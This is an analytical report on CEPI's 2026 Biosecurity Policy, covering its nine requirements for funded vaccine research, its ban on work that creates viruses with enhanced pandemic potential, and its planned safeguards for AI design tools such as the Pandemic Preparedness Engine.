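# CEPI's biosecurity policy and its handling of dual-use research

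## What CEPI is and how its biosecurity policy came about

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an international partnership of governments, foundations, companies and civil-society organisations that pays for the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. In February 2026 it published its first Biosecurity Policy, a set of rules for the laboratories and companies it funds. The rules address the risks that a virus escapes by accident during vaccine research and that somebody misuses the viruses, data or tools involved. They also bar work that CEPI expects to make a virus more dangerous to people.

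### What CEPI pays for, and with whose money

CEPI launched at Davos in January 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. In its first call for proposals, it sought vaccines against the MERS coronavirus, Nipah virus and Lassa virus. Its second call was for platforms, which are production methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new virus. CEPI added Ebola, Rift Valley fever and chikungunya to its targets, and then COVID-19. Its best-known goal is now the 100 Days Mission, which is to have a vaccine against a new viral threat within 100 days of its identification.

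CEPI's early backers were Norway, Germany, Japan, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, with single-year sums from Australia, Belgium and Canada. The amounts have since grown. The strategic plan for 2022–2026 called for $3.5 billion, and CEPI has requested $2.5 billion for the next plan (Ravelo, 2026, *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*). Some of Canada's money comes from a security budget, the Weapons Threat Reduction Program, which by 2023 had given CAD 24 million for vaccines against pathogens of security concern (CEPI, 2023). The program later paid for CEPI's biosecurity strategy.

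CEPI passes most of this money on to other organizations. The European Union also funds CEPI and lets it make grants of up to €35 million each to third parties because, according to a funding call in the EU's research database, CORDIS, CEPI lacks the capacity to develop medical countermeasures itself. Any risk from its research therefore arises at the facilities of the organizations it funds.

Some of that risk is unavoidable, because developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus nearly always requires working with the virus at some point. Researchers store samples, test blood from patients and volunteers, and run challenge studies, in which they infect vaccinated animals to see whether the vaccine protects them. When CEPI (2026) invited proposals for vaccines against Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, it listed challenge studies among the work it would fund and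 offered applicants access to animal models through its laboratory network. Any of these steps can infect a worker or release a virus. An insider or a thief could also take a sample, and someone outside the laboratory could misuse the research it publishes.

CEPI's *Biosecurity Strategy* (2024) cites the anthrax letters of 2001 and the exposure of staff to anthrax at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014. Both examples involve a bacterium, and the strategy cites no incident from CEPI's own projects, so they illustrate how laboratories fail in general and do not measure CEPI's record. The strategy adds that most of CEPI's priority pathogens pass between animals and people, so an escape could also harm wildlife, pets and livestock.

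### The terms

CEPI's Biosecurity Policy covers both biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety means measures, such as sealed cabinets with filtered air, that prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity means measures, such as locking freezers and recording who holds the keys, that prevent the theft, misuse or unauthorised release of biological materials and of the related skills, equipment and data. Usage varies between institutions. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, uses "biosecurity" for the management of risks to human, animal and plant life in general.

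Research is "dual use" when the same result can serve good and bad ends. In the strategy's foreword, CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, gives the example of gene insertion, a technique that one scientist may use to cure a disease and another person may use to help a virus evade vaccines and drugs. Much of biology is dual use in this loose sense, so policymakers usually use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which covers legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm.

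Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Read literally, the term includes adapting a harmless virus to grow better in a vaccine factory, but in policy debates it usually means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous. The two meanings cause a good deal of confusion. CEPI's policy instead uses its own term, "virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential".

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, such as data or methods that could help someone cause harm. Laboratory containment does not reduce this risk, and nobody can take back a method once it is published.

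### What a funder can do

A funder can set conditions on the work it pays for in any laboratory or country, whereas a laboratory's safety committee has authority only over its own staff and a government only over its own territory. The funder can also set those conditions before the work begins, when experiments are easiest to change.

A 2019 contract for a chikungunya vaccine, public in redacted form, shows how this works in practice (Valneva and CEPI, 2019). CEPI paid Valneva six months in advance and owed nothing further while Valneva was in breach of a material obligation. Valneva had to hold its subcontractors to the laws, policies and procedures that applied to Valneva itself, and CEPI had to approve any subcontractor not already named in the project plan. CEPI could also add new policies during the project. If Valneva objected, the two parties' compliance officers would try to settle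 the matter before it went to a formal dispute process.

The same contract also limited CEPI's leverage. New policies did not apply retroactively, and the agreement prevailed over any CEPI policy that conflicted with it. A funder also cannot prosecute anyone, and an institution that dislikes its conditions can look for money elsewhere. The availability of other funding is one reason CEPI wants other funders to adopt similar rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, observed that many funders do not conduct rigorous biosecurity reviews when they decide on awards. NTI works with CEPI on the Bio Funders Compact, a voluntary pledge for research funders.

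CEPI's conditions matter more than a national agency's would because it funds work in many countries, and oversight varies widely among them. In its 2024 strategy, CEPI put its portfolio at about $3.1 billion in more than 50 countries. (The foreword describes this as the portfolio under management and the executive summary as the amount invested since CEPI's launch, so it is safer to treat it as a cumulative total.) CEPI cites the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' preparedness, for the finding that fewer than 6% of countries oversee dual-use research.

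The six per cent figure covers all countries, not only those where CEPI works, but it gives a rough bound. Six per cent of some 195 countries is fewer than twelve, so even if CEPI worked in all of them, close to forty of its fifty or so countries would have no national oversight of dual-use research. The share of CEPI's money that goes to unsupervised work may be less than four-fifths, since the larger grants may be concentrated in countries that have rules, and an institution may keep stricter rules than its government. Still, in many places CEPI's conditions may be the only outside check on misuse.

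### Before 2023

There is no public record of CEPI binding awardees to its own biosafety or biosecurity rules before 2023. The few contract terms that are public suggest it relied on national law and general good practice.

Under the compliance clause of the 2019 contract, Valneva had to follow applicable laws, CEPI's listed policies, and good laboratory, clinical and manufacturing practice. Those three codes mainly protect data reliability, trial participants and product quality. Good laboratory practice is not a containment standard. The contract defines "Safety Issues" as concerns about the safety or efficacy of the vaccine under study. The closest thing to a laboratory-safety duty is in the force majeure clause, under which both parties would keep working through an outbreak "with all due health and safety precautions".

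The schedule listing CEPI's policies as of 2019 is blacked out in the public copy, so it could have included a relevant policy. Contract terms for another vaccine company, Dynavax, make that less likely. The terms, as reproduced in Law Insider's *CEPI Third Party Code Sample Clauses*, list CEPI policies on equitable access, animal research, clinical trials, conflicts of interest, scientific integrity and travel, but none on biosecurity. CEPI's later account is also consistent with the absence of such a policy. In 2024 it identified research funders' variable biosafety and biosecurity oversight as a weakness, and it included itself among those funders.

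### From a new team to a published policy

CEPI says its biosecurity team began in August 2023. The following month it announced Andrew Hebbeler as its first Director of Biosecurity. He had led work on health and life sciences at the White House science office and, before that, run biological programmes at NTI. Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program gave CAD 1 million towards the work. Hebbeler's team began by mapping who was doing what in the field, and consulted about 150 governments, companies and civil-society bodies.

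In March 2024 Hatchett appointed a Biosecurity Strategy Group of nine external advisers from five continents. They included the chair of the International Federation of Biosafety Associations, the head of virology at India's medical research council, and an official of the Canadian programme that was paying for the strategy.

CEPI launched the strategy on 25 September 2024, during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly, as Kelland (2024), in *CEPI puts new biosecurity strategy at heart of 100 Days Mission*, reported. It has five priorities, each paired with a weakness that the mapping had turned up:

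- better identification and oversight of risk, by CEPI and by other funders;
- stronger biosafety and biosecurity at partner laboratories, and closer ties between the health and security communities;
- biosafety and biosecurity that support equity between richer and poorer countries;
- monitoring and reduction of risks from new technologies, AI among them;
- innovation in biosafety and biosecurity themselves.

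The strategy contained no actions, milestones or dates. CEPI promised those for early 2025 and delivered them in April in its *Biosecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2025), which covers 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can use the plan to check CEPI's progress because it gives a target quarter for most activities. Three of the central activities were due in the third quarter of 2025: the Biosecurity Policy and its procedure, a risk assessment framework for all projects, and the start of staff training.

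CEPI missed its deadline for the policy. Its board approved the text in December 2025, and CEPI published it on 5 February 2026, a little over four months after the target quarter ended. In the announcement, *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, Shallcross and Hebbeler credit extensive consultation and technical review and do not mention the earlier deadline. A four-month delay is modest for a first policy that has to work in some fifty countries, but just over half of the plan's two-year span had passed by the time the policy appeared. CEPI would apply the policy first to new awardees while working with existing partners, and would write the policy's nine areas of requirements into its Third Party Code, the standard terms for everyone it contracts with. CEPI expected the revised code to take effect in mid-2026.

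In its strategy for 2027–2031, known as CEPI 3.0, CEPI describes biosecurity as a cross-cutting theme, alongside innovation, equitable access and regional partnerships. Biosecurity is meant to shape both the choice of viral families to study and the review of individual awards. CEPI anticipated this in its 2025 plan and concluded that it would not need a separate biosecurity plan after 2026. This integration may give biosecurity more weight inside the organisation. It could also make progress harder to follow from outside, because CEPI's description of success by 2031 (partners who "consistently identify risks", platforms that are "safe, secure and ready") includes no numbers or dates.

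### Speed, fair access and caution

CEPI wants vaccines within 100 days, scientists in poorer countries to take a full part in making them, and none of its own projects to start an outbreak. These aims can conflict, and CEPI promises oversight in the implementation plan "without unduly impeding speed or equity".

To avoid slowing the response to an outbreak, CEPI wants laboratories to agree on rules and practise them beforehand, so that nobody has to negotiate them during the outbreak. Its biosecurity team says that laboratories with stronger risk management switched quickly to the new virus during COVID-19 because they already had the necessary practices in place. This is plausible, but the team names no laboratories and gives no figures. Laboratories with good risk management also tend to have more money and staff, which would help them move fast anyway.

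Researchers can settle questions of storage, training and transport years ahead, but not how easily a new virus spreads or what containment it needs. CEPI hopes to reduce this uncertainty by studying whole viral families in advance, so that researchers can infer precautions for a new virus from its relatives. The 2024 strategy still acknowledges that researchers need to pause at some points in vaccine development to consider the risks.

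CEPI acknowledges that its rules could become a barrier to fair access. A requirement that a rich institute meets with its existing staff may shut out a laboratory that has no biosafety officer. CEPI argues that clear, published criteria can also help little-known laboratories by giving them a standard they can show they have met. To help partners meet its criteria, it planned to pilot ISO 35001, the international standard for managing biological risk, at up to ten of the institutions it sponsors. It is still not settled who will pay for such improvements in the long run, and in 2024 CEPI found no shared view of how to divide the costs and the accountability.

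If its requirements conflict with national law, CEPI expects partners to apply the highest standard the law permits and to tell CEPI about the conflict. CEPI has no comparable rule for conflicts between speed and caution. Neither the strategy nor the plan defines how much delay would be "undue", so CEPI has to weigh speed against caution when it reviews each award.

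## Taking a funded project through the policy, including its test for enhanced viruses

The Biosecurity Policy sets nine requirements for anyone CEPI pays to do research. Awardees report how they meet them on a self-assessment form. The table shows the requirements as Shallcross and Hebbeler listed them when the policy came out, alongside the evidence that CEPI (2026) asks for in the April version of the form.

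| Requirement | Evidence CEPI asks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow the biosafety and biosecurity laws, regulations and policies that apply | The main laws where the work takes place, and any other frameworks in use |
| 2. Assess biosafety and biosecurity risks | A sample of completed assessments covering the whole workflow, with managers' approval |
| 3. Manage and oversee the project effectively | A description of the oversight system |
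| 4. Collect, manage and store samples according to best practice | A list of standards, or the written procedures |
| 5. Prepare for emergencies | A list of the incidents the plans cover, and the plans "where appropriate" |
| 6. Protect sensitive data | A list of the standards in use |
| 7. Assess whether the work could generate a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential (VEEPP) | A full description of any such work |
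| 8. Buy synthetic DNA and RNA responsibly | A signature that the supplier is suitable, or notice that none is available |
| 9. Develop and apply emerging technologies responsibly | A separate risk form, if the project uses or develops AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences |

The awardee declares each requirement fully met, partially met or not applicable. Partial compliance need not rule out a project, because awardees can use the form's last column to request money for improvements. In the February version, CEPI (2026) asked partners to highlight "any gaps". By April it was asking for areas that "would benefit from investment". The new wording may get franker answers, since applicants competing for a grant have little reason to point out gaps, but it may also encourage laboratories that are already safe to request equipment.

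Most of this evidence is the awardee's own description. CEPI asks for documents only for risk assessments and, in some cases, for sample handling and emergency plans. A reviewer could spot a missing procedure from this evidence but could not tell whether staff follow the procedures that exist.

### The rule on synthetic DNA and RNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers. Some suppliers screen their orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Under the policy, awardees may buy only from suppliers that screen.

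CEPI asks for very little proof of this. The awardee signs a statement and does not have to name the supplier. If no suitable supplier is available, the awardee must tell CEPI, but the form doesn't explain what happens next. Shallcross and Hebbeler describe the policy's requirement as covering synthesis equipment as well as services, but the form mentions only services. A laboratory with its own synthesiser may have no outside supplier to screen its sequences, so it should describe its own checks even though the form has no line for them.

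### From the call to CEPI's decision

Applicants should first learn of the policy from the call for proposals, but CEPI's 2026 calls have been inconsistent. The April edition of its main vaccine call, *Innovations to Prepare for Future Epidemics and Pandemics* (2026), omits the Biosecurity Policy from its list of research policies and includes no biosecurity criterion for reviewers. Several links in that list go to documents from 2019, so CEPI may have reused an old list. CEPI's *Call for Proposals* (2026) for Bundibugyo vaccines, which opened on 29 May, lists the policy among the award conditions but still has no biosecurity criterion for reviewers.

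CEPI's *Call for Proposals* (2026) on evidence for vaccine decisions, a June call for supporting research on the same virus, goes further. Applicants for its laboratory and clinical workstream should show appropriate biosafety and biosecurity measures, and reviewers consider whether procedures and facilities are suitable for handling clinical specimens and live virus. The modelling workstream has no such criterion, which is reasonable for work done on computers, although it also invites AI methods.

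The May call funds animal challenge studies, which can involve live virus, but has no biosecurity criterion, while the June call, which covers tests on blood samples, has one. The differences between the calls therefore do not simply reflect risk. CEPI can still impose the policy by contract when a call omits it, but some applicants will then plan and budget their work before they know the rules.

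The policy's flowchart sorts projects into low, medium or high biorisk. A risk assessment is mandatory whatever the rating, and CEPI offers partners a template for it from the World Health Organization's guidance on laboratory biosecurity. WHO begins with a decision tree for "high-consequence research". The researcher considers whether the laboratory will culture, create or modify a biological agent, whether the material has worrying properties, whom or what a release could harm, and whether anyone could misuse the knowledge or products.

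The template then covers staff, buildings, inventories and information systems. The researcher rates the initial risk of each activity on WHO's five-grade scale, chooses controls and rates the risk that remains. If the initial risk is "high", the controls must be in place before work starts. If it is "very high", the laboratory should also consider alternatives to the activity. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the laboratory can add controls, narrow the work or move it to a better-equipped laboratory. CEPI's flowchart has three grades, so a partner that uses both scales should state which one each rating comes from.

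The awardee must also show that the expected benefit justifies the risk. CEPI's stated aim is that the benefits of the research it supports "always outweigh the risks", but deciding whether they do requires judgement. A vaccine's benefits depend on whether an outbreak occurs and whether the vaccine works, while the risk depends on rare accidents and on what other people might do with the results. Two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same project, so the outcome may depend on who assesses it.

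Under the June call, CEPI sends eligible proposals to internal and independent external experts, whom it checks for conflicts of interest, and makes funding recommendations to its board after technical and financial due diligence. CEPI does not say whether any of the experts must know biosecurity. In a June 2025 tender, CEPI (2025) also sought contractors who could, among other tasks, assess biosafety and biosecurity risks for vaccine projects and recommend ways to reduce them.

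CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026), a form for projects that develop AI tools, lists the decisions CEPI can make. CEPI can ask for more information, reject the proposal, refer it for "further CEPI governance evaluation", agree in principle subject to extra oversight, or accept it. CEPI's biosecurity team and its scientific or technical team both sign the form. The general self-assessment form has no matching section, so there is no comparable record of who at CEPI approved an ordinary laboratory project and on what terms.

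### While the work is under way

Under the policy, each project needs a person accountable for biosafety and biosecurity. A biosecurity manager signs the self-assessment and promises to report any change in the measures it describes. In a project with several partners, the manager makes this promise to the lead awardee, which reports to CEPI. CEPI may therefore learn of a problem at a small partner laboratory late, or not at all if the lead awardee plays it down.

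Concerns can reach CEPI without going through the lead awardee. On its compliance page, CEPI encourages all its contracting parties to report concerns, risk events and near misses promptly, and it runs an electronic reporting channel. CEPI requires anyone who knows of or suspects danger or wrongdoing at work to speak up. Near misses are especially useful to a funder because they reveal weak procedures before anyone gets hurt, but staff report them only if they do not expect punishment.

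Awardees need an emergency plan in place before an incident happens. CEPI asks them which incidents their plan covers, and a sensible list would include theft and loss of data as well as spills and infections. In April 2026 CEPI was still developing its template, so partners without a plan had to start from WHO's guidance or their own.

CEPI can audit compliance and impose sanctions up to loss of funding. Withdrawing money is a strong threat to a laboratory that depends on it, but doing so may also stop the vaccine. CEPI would find it hardest to withdraw funding from the only developer of a promising vaccine during an outbreak. For lesser failings, an improvement plan funded by CEPI would usually make more sense, and the form already has a column for requesting one.

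Both published forms cover the start of a project and changes to it. Neither has a closing declaration, although samples and data remain after the last payment. An awardee would benefit from deciding in its project plan who will keep or destroy them.

### The test for enhanced viruses

Most of the nine requirements are about doing research safely, but the seventh can rule a project out altogether. It bars work that would "seek or achieve" a VEEPP, a virus modified so that it poses a greater epidemic or pandemic risk to people than the form found in nature. Projects are judged by what can "reasonably be anticipated", and the threshold is "significant societal harm".

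The policy also lists eight outcomes of concern, among them a changed host range and the evasion of vaccines. The list is close to the one in WHO's decision tree, which is longer and includes these properties relevant to viruses:

- resistance to treatments or vaccines;
- easier transmission;
- greater ability to cause disease;
- a change in the species or tissues the agent can infect;
- evasion of detection and diagnosis;
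- greater stability or resistance to decontamination;
- a change in the host's susceptibility;
- the ability to bypass natural immunity;
- greater capacity to spread, or easier release.

WHO uses its list to decide which work needs closer assessment, while CEPI uses its list to help decide what it will not fund. WHO considers harm to people, animals, plants, the environment and national security, but CEPI's definition covers only risk to people. A modification that made a virus more harmful to cattle but no more harmful to people would therefore be high-consequence research for WHO but fall outside CEPI's definition of a VEEPP. It would still need a risk assessment under requirement 2.

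The comparison with the wild type narrows the ban considerably. An unmodified Ebola virus is extremely dangerous but is not a VEEPP. Nor is a weakened vaccine strain that regains some of its strength, as long as it is no more dangerous than the natural virus. The comparison is less helpful for a fast-evolving virus, because "the wild type" could mean the original strain or the one now in circulation, and whether the virus counts as a VEEPP may depend on which the assessor chooses.

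The policy also leaves unclear how the definition and the list fit together. Ordinary vaccine research can change a virus's host range or touch on vaccine evasion without making the virus more dangerous to people, so the ban would catch a good deal of routine work if any listed outcome were enough. The more natural reading is that the modified virus must meet all three conditions: show a listed outcome, pose more risk to people than the wild type and be capable of significant societal harm. Many decisions would then depend on the last condition, yet the policy gives no number of cases or deaths and no worked example to show what "significant" means.

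The verbs "seek" and "achieve" raise a separate problem, because the first concerns the researcher's purpose and the second concerns the result, which nobody knows when CEPI awards the money. The phrase "reasonably be anticipated" helps, because the assessor can consider what an informed person would expect beforehand. An awardee therefore cannot escape the rule by saying that the dangerous result was not the aim. A true surprise is harder to classify, because the researcher has achieved the virus without seeking it or being able to anticipate it. The prudent course is then to stop, secure the material and tell CEPI, which the signed duty to report changes may require anyway.

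In the FAQ published with the policy, CEPI says flatly that it does not support gain-of-function research. Read literally, this is much broader than the policy, since it would exclude even harmless adaptations that the VEEPP rule does not cover. CEPI presumably means the term in its narrower sense. The policy's wording is the better guide for deciding a real case, because CEPI is writing the policy into its contract terms. The FAQ is still useful evidence that CEPI is very reluctant to support borderline projects.

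The policy names no panel to settle VEEPP questions, and CEPI has described no outside review for enhanced viruses like the one it uses for some animal research. In the May call, Britain's National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research reviews proposals that use monkeys, dogs and certain other animals once they reach due diligence, and CEPI uses the centre's advice in funding decisions and grant terms. CEPI's biosecurity staff may well judge enhanced-virus cases competently, but they work for an organisation whose mission is to get vaccines made quickly, and an independent opinion would carry more weight with outsiders.

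The policy allows documented exceptions, but it is also unclear whether these extend to the VEEPP rule. In the AI form, applicants have to state whether laboratory or animal work is likely to generate a VEEPP and, if so, give an "appropriate justification". No justification could be appropriate if the ban were absolute, so the wording may mean that CEPI sometimes approves such work. But CEPI may only want the information so that it can properly reject the proposal, which is one of the listed outcomes. An applicant should treat the ban as firm unless CEPI confirms an exception in writing.

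A dedicated VEEPP form could clear up much of this. CEPI's biosecurity resources page still listed that form as "in development" in April 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether CEPI has finished it since. The page is not fully reliable, because it also listed the AI form as in development when a version dated 2 February was already online. In the meantime, the April self-assessment gives partners one instruction, which is to send CEPI a full description of any work that may generate a VEEPP.

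### Three hypothetical projects

Suppose a company wants to run a human trial of a vaccine made of a single viral protein. The vaccine contains no virus, and nobody modifies one, so under the policy's text the project clearly cannot produce a VEEPP. The company still has to meet the other requirements that apply, including those on storing volunteers' samples and, if it orders the gene for the protein, those on buying synthetic DNA. If a laboratory tests the volunteers' blood against live virus, that step needs its own risk assessment and suitable containment, but using an unmodified virus does not trigger the ban.

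**Adapting a virus to a laboratory animal.** Some viruses do not make the usual laboratory animals ill, so researchers cannot see whether a vaccine protects the animals. Researchers can adapt the virus to the animal, but this changes its host range, one of the eight outcomes, and WHO specifically flags the inadvertent selection of such changes. Under the cumulative reading, adaptation alone does not meet the test, and the assessor also has to ask whether the adapted virus would be more dangerous to people.

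Sometimes there is good evidence that it would not be, for instance from close relatives of the virus, and the project then falls outside the ban. When nobody knows, the text gives no answer, because it does not specify how likely an outcome has to be before someone could "reasonably" anticipate it, or whether the applicant or CEPI bears the burden of proof. An applicant can often avoid the question by using one of the established animal models in CEPI's laboratory network, which is easier to defend than adapting a virus afresh.

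**Checking whether variants escape a candidate vaccine.** In its April call, CEPI creates demand for this work by seeking vaccines that protect against "potential variants and related viruses". The classification depends on where the variants come from. If the researchers test blood from vaccinated people against variants already found in nature, they have modified nothing and the project passes. It probably also passes if they use a pseudovirus, a stand-in that carries the surface protein of the virus under study but cannot spread as that virus does. In its June call, CEPI lists pseudovirus tests among the approaches it would fund.

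A project that set out to make a live virus able to escape the vaccine would be very different, because vaccine evasion is a listed outcome and the researchers would be seeking it. The applicant could point out that hardly anyone has had the experimental vaccine, but this is a weak argument that the virus would be no more dangerous to people than the wild type. A change that defeats immunity from the vaccine may also defeat immunity from infection, and the vaccine may later come into wide use. The policy's text points towards refusal, although the applicant could still argue over "significant societal harm". If the researchers only predict escape variants on a computer, they make no virus, and the relevant requirements are those on AI tools and sensitive data.

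### New awards, existing awards and the Third Party Code

CEPI can include the policy in a new awardee's agreement before anyone signs. For existing awards, whether the policy applies depends on the contract. If other contracts have terms like Valneva's, which ruled out retroactive policies, CEPI can bring future work under the policy but may have to negotiate over work already agreed. An existing partner should check its contract and ask CEPI to confirm in writing when the policy starts to apply.

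In both the May and June calls, CEPI still linked to the 2025 edition of its Third Party Code. A revised code was expected in mid-2026, but it is unconfirmed whether it has since come into force. Awardees under the two Bundibugyo calls have notice of the biosecurity policy either way, because CEPI lists it separately from the code.

CEPI has begun its pilot of ISO 35001 for partners that need help to meet the requirements. The standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, checks performance and corrects faults, and does not prescribe a single laboratory design. A supplementary guide, announced in January 2026 by the biosafety association ABSA International, sets this out as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting.

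The pilot's partner institutions met in Johannesburg from 30 March to 1 April 2026 to begin the implementation phase, according to KAVI-ICR, a Kenyan clinical research institute taking part. They worked on a mentoring and training scheme and on a phased plan that takes account of each laboratory's risks. The participants are volunteers from CEPI's existing laboratory and manufacturing networks. They are probably more interested in biosafety than the average partner, so good results among them would not show that the approach works in a laboratory that joined only because its contract required it.

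## Handling hazardous data and AI design tools

A vaccine project can create a risk of misuse even if nobody handles a virus. Data on which mutations let a virus escape antibodies can help researchers design a vaccine, but could also help someone defeat it. An AI model trained on those data may make them easier to apply. Requirement 6 of the Biosecurity Policy covers sensitive data, and requirement 9 covers emerging technologies, mainly AI.

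### Sensitive data

CEPI (2026) asks for a list of standards under requirement 6, which could consist of ISO 27001, the international standard for information security, and the local privacy law. Both are useful because the controls that protect patient records from theft also protect hazardous data. But neither helps decide which data are hazardous, so a laboratory that encrypts its volunteers' records could post its escape mutations on a public server without breaching either.

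Biologists have no agreed way to make that decision. In a discussion that the National Academies recorded, James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, called for a shared vocabulary and "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard. Until such norms exist, two awardees could classify the same dataset differently. An awardee can at least record in the project plan which expected results might be hazardous, who may see them and where copies are kept.

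### AI tools

Requirement 9 already matters because CEPI uses AI in some current projects. CEPI wrote the AI risk form for projects that develop AI tools, but some awardees who only use them must also complete it. Only a developer can answer some of the questions, such as how the training data were filtered. An awardee who uses somebody else's model can describe its own use and attach whatever the developer has published.

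The form covers large language models, biological design tools (AI models trained on biological data that predict or design molecules), systems that join the two, and agents. Applicants score their own tool on four questions:

- whether it would help an expert cause harm more easily than existing tools do;
- whether it would help a non-expert cause harm;
- how far it works without human guidance;
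- how its benefits compare with its risks.

Comparing a tool with existing ones is reasonable, since a model that adds nothing to what anyone can download adds little risk. But each new tool becomes part of the baseline for the next, so if each is slightly more capable than the last, every project can truthfully report a "minimal increase" while the total risk grows a good deal.

The first three scoring questions use a four-point scale, but the table for the remaining risk uses five points. Its first line gives a project 5, the worst score, if it involves any laboratory work and 1 if it involves none. A team that releases a powerful model to everyone but does no laboratory work therefore scores better on that line than a team that makes harmless proteins in a laboratory. CEPI gives no rule for combining the scores and no threshold for rejection, so the reviewers' judgement probably matters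 more than the scores.

CEPI also has stronger powers under the form. It can require outside experts to evaluate a tool that poses a high or uncertain risk. It can also require managed access, in which users' access to data or tools depends on the risk these pose and the checks the user has passed. Applicants who want to make a tool fully open-source must justify the decision. This may be the most important question on the form, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

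The policy also expects awardees to follow community commitments that protein designers drew up in 2024. The signatories promised to do research that benefits society and to avoid work likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse. They agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, to help improve that screening, to evaluate the risks of their AI systems and to support the response to outbreaks. The commitments are voluntary and no outside body enforces them. CEPI could make them binding on its awardees by contract, although only some are easy to check. It could use invoices to confirm where a laboratory bought its DNA, but people may disagree about what counts as "overall harm".

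### The Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI's largest AI project is the Pandemic Preparedness Engine (PPX), a platform to speed up vaccine development against unknown threats. In CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Hebbeler compares it to a ChatGPT for vaccine developers and predicts it could reduce months or years of work to days or even hours. It would help users follow outbreaks, choose vaccine targets and design clinical trials. Carter and Olsen add in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that the platform would have "agentic" capabilities, meaning it could plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

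The evidence for such a large gain in speed is thin. CEPI's example is SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that it funded and South Korea licensed in June 2022. CEPI calls it the first authorised vaccine developed using AI. SKYCovione shows that a computer-designed protein can become a licensed vaccine, but the licence came more than two years into the pandemic.

The platform brings data and tools together, which would make it useful to vaccine developers but also attractive to malicious users. CEPI is already building a related vaccine library. According to CEPI's *disease x* page, the library holds sequences and receptor-binding proteins for selected viral families, along with software for designing vaccine antigens. Much of this may be harmless on its own, but an AI agent that can search all of it and connect the results could give a user something that no single dataset contains.

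CEPI plans several layers of protection. Carter and Olsen wrote after March 2026 that technical development of the PPX was "just beginning", and they did not describe any layer as finished. It is unconfirmed whether CEPI has completed one since.

| Layer | How it would work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users pass stricter checks to reach riskier data and tools | Planned, with design under way |
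| Federated data | Data stay in separate places instead of one central store | Planned |
| Cybersecurity | Technical defences keep intruders out | Planned |
| Risk assessment and guardrails | CEPI assesses the data and models it adds, and limits what they can do | Planned |
| Biosecurity agent | An AI agent watches the system and flags possible misuse | Proposed |

CEPI has developed managed access further than any other layer. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, argue that it reduces the chance of illegitimate use and gives a tool's owner a basis for overseeing what users do. An owner who knows who the users are can investigate a suspicious request, which is impossible once people can download the model anonymously. Sarah Carter is a biosecurity consultant at CEPI, so the framework is not independent support for CEPI's plan.

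Tiers are harder to apply to an agentic platform than to a single tool. CEPI intends to set each tier by the risk of the data or tool, but a user could combine several low-risk items to produce a high-risk result. CEPI would need to check what the whole system, as well as each part, can do at each tier.

Federated data and cybersecurity protect mainly against outsiders. If each institution keeps its own data, a thief who breaks into one site does not get everything. The arrangement may also suit countries and companies that do not want to hand over their data. But every site needs adequate security, and keeping data apart does little against an approved user who can query all the sites through the platform.

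Risk assessment and guardrails would apply to the data and models that CEPI adds to the platform. Assessing a model when CEPI adds it is necessary but may not be enough, because new data or another tool can change what the model can do. CEPI would need to repeat the assessment after major changes.

The biosecurity agent could follow a user's whole sequence of requests, so it could detect harmless steps that add up to a harmful one. It would also have to distinguish misuse from vaccine research, which can look similar. Too many false alarms would slow legitimate users during an outbreak, while an agent that flagged too little would give false reassurance. Carter and Olsen say only that such an agent "could" oversee the system, and they expect the details to change.

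### What outside experts have contributed

CEPI is working with Sentinel Bio, an American philanthropy, on rules for access to the PPX and on identifying, before it opens, how it could be misused. It has also begun working with RAND, an American research organisation, to identify misuse scenarios and decide which safeguards should come first. RAND had already worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on an index of the risks from biological AI tools. In its AI form, CEPI refers applicants to that index.

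CEPI has announced the RAND collaboration but not its findings. Keeping the scenarios confidential makes sense because a list of ways to misuse the platform would be an information hazard. CEPI could still report how many scenarios RAND tested and what changed as a result.

RAND's wider work supports a similar approach. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) described nine measures for preventing a large AI-enabled biological attack, drawn from a report with a RAND lead author. One is to manage access to dangerous information, including tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. The lead author thought AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. If that is right, CEPI still has time to finish its safeguards before the platform opens.

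CEPI also held a technical meeting on biosecurity in November 2025, where participants discussed how to ensure that responsible users anywhere in the world can reach the data and tools they need. CEPI and WHO's regional office for Africa then held a workshop in Nairobi on 3–4 March 2026 on the PPX and other AI tools. According to Carter and Olsen, workshop participants wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context and respect equitable access, and they wanted representative and transparent bodies to oversee those decisions. CEPI has not yet shown how it will meet these requests in governing the platform.

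### Who counts as a trusted user

CEPI wants to define "clear, objective criteria" for access in advance, which differs slightly from deciding according to context. Fixed criteria protect applicants from arbitrary refusals and allow quick decisions in an emergency, but they can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose. For example, if CEPI required users of the riskiest tools to work under national oversight of dual-use research, it would exclude researchers in almost every country, and nearly all those in poorer countries, because so few countries have such oversight.

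Less drastic criteria, such as a long publication record, a biosafety officer or a well-known employer, could have a similar effect because they are easier to meet at a rich university than at a provincial hospital. Reviewers who judge each case in context could make allowances for this, but they may also trust familiar institutions more readily. One way to reconcile the two approaches would be to require every user to prove the same things, such as identity, purpose and supervision, but accept different kinds of evidence. For example, a regional laboratory network could vouch for a small hospital.

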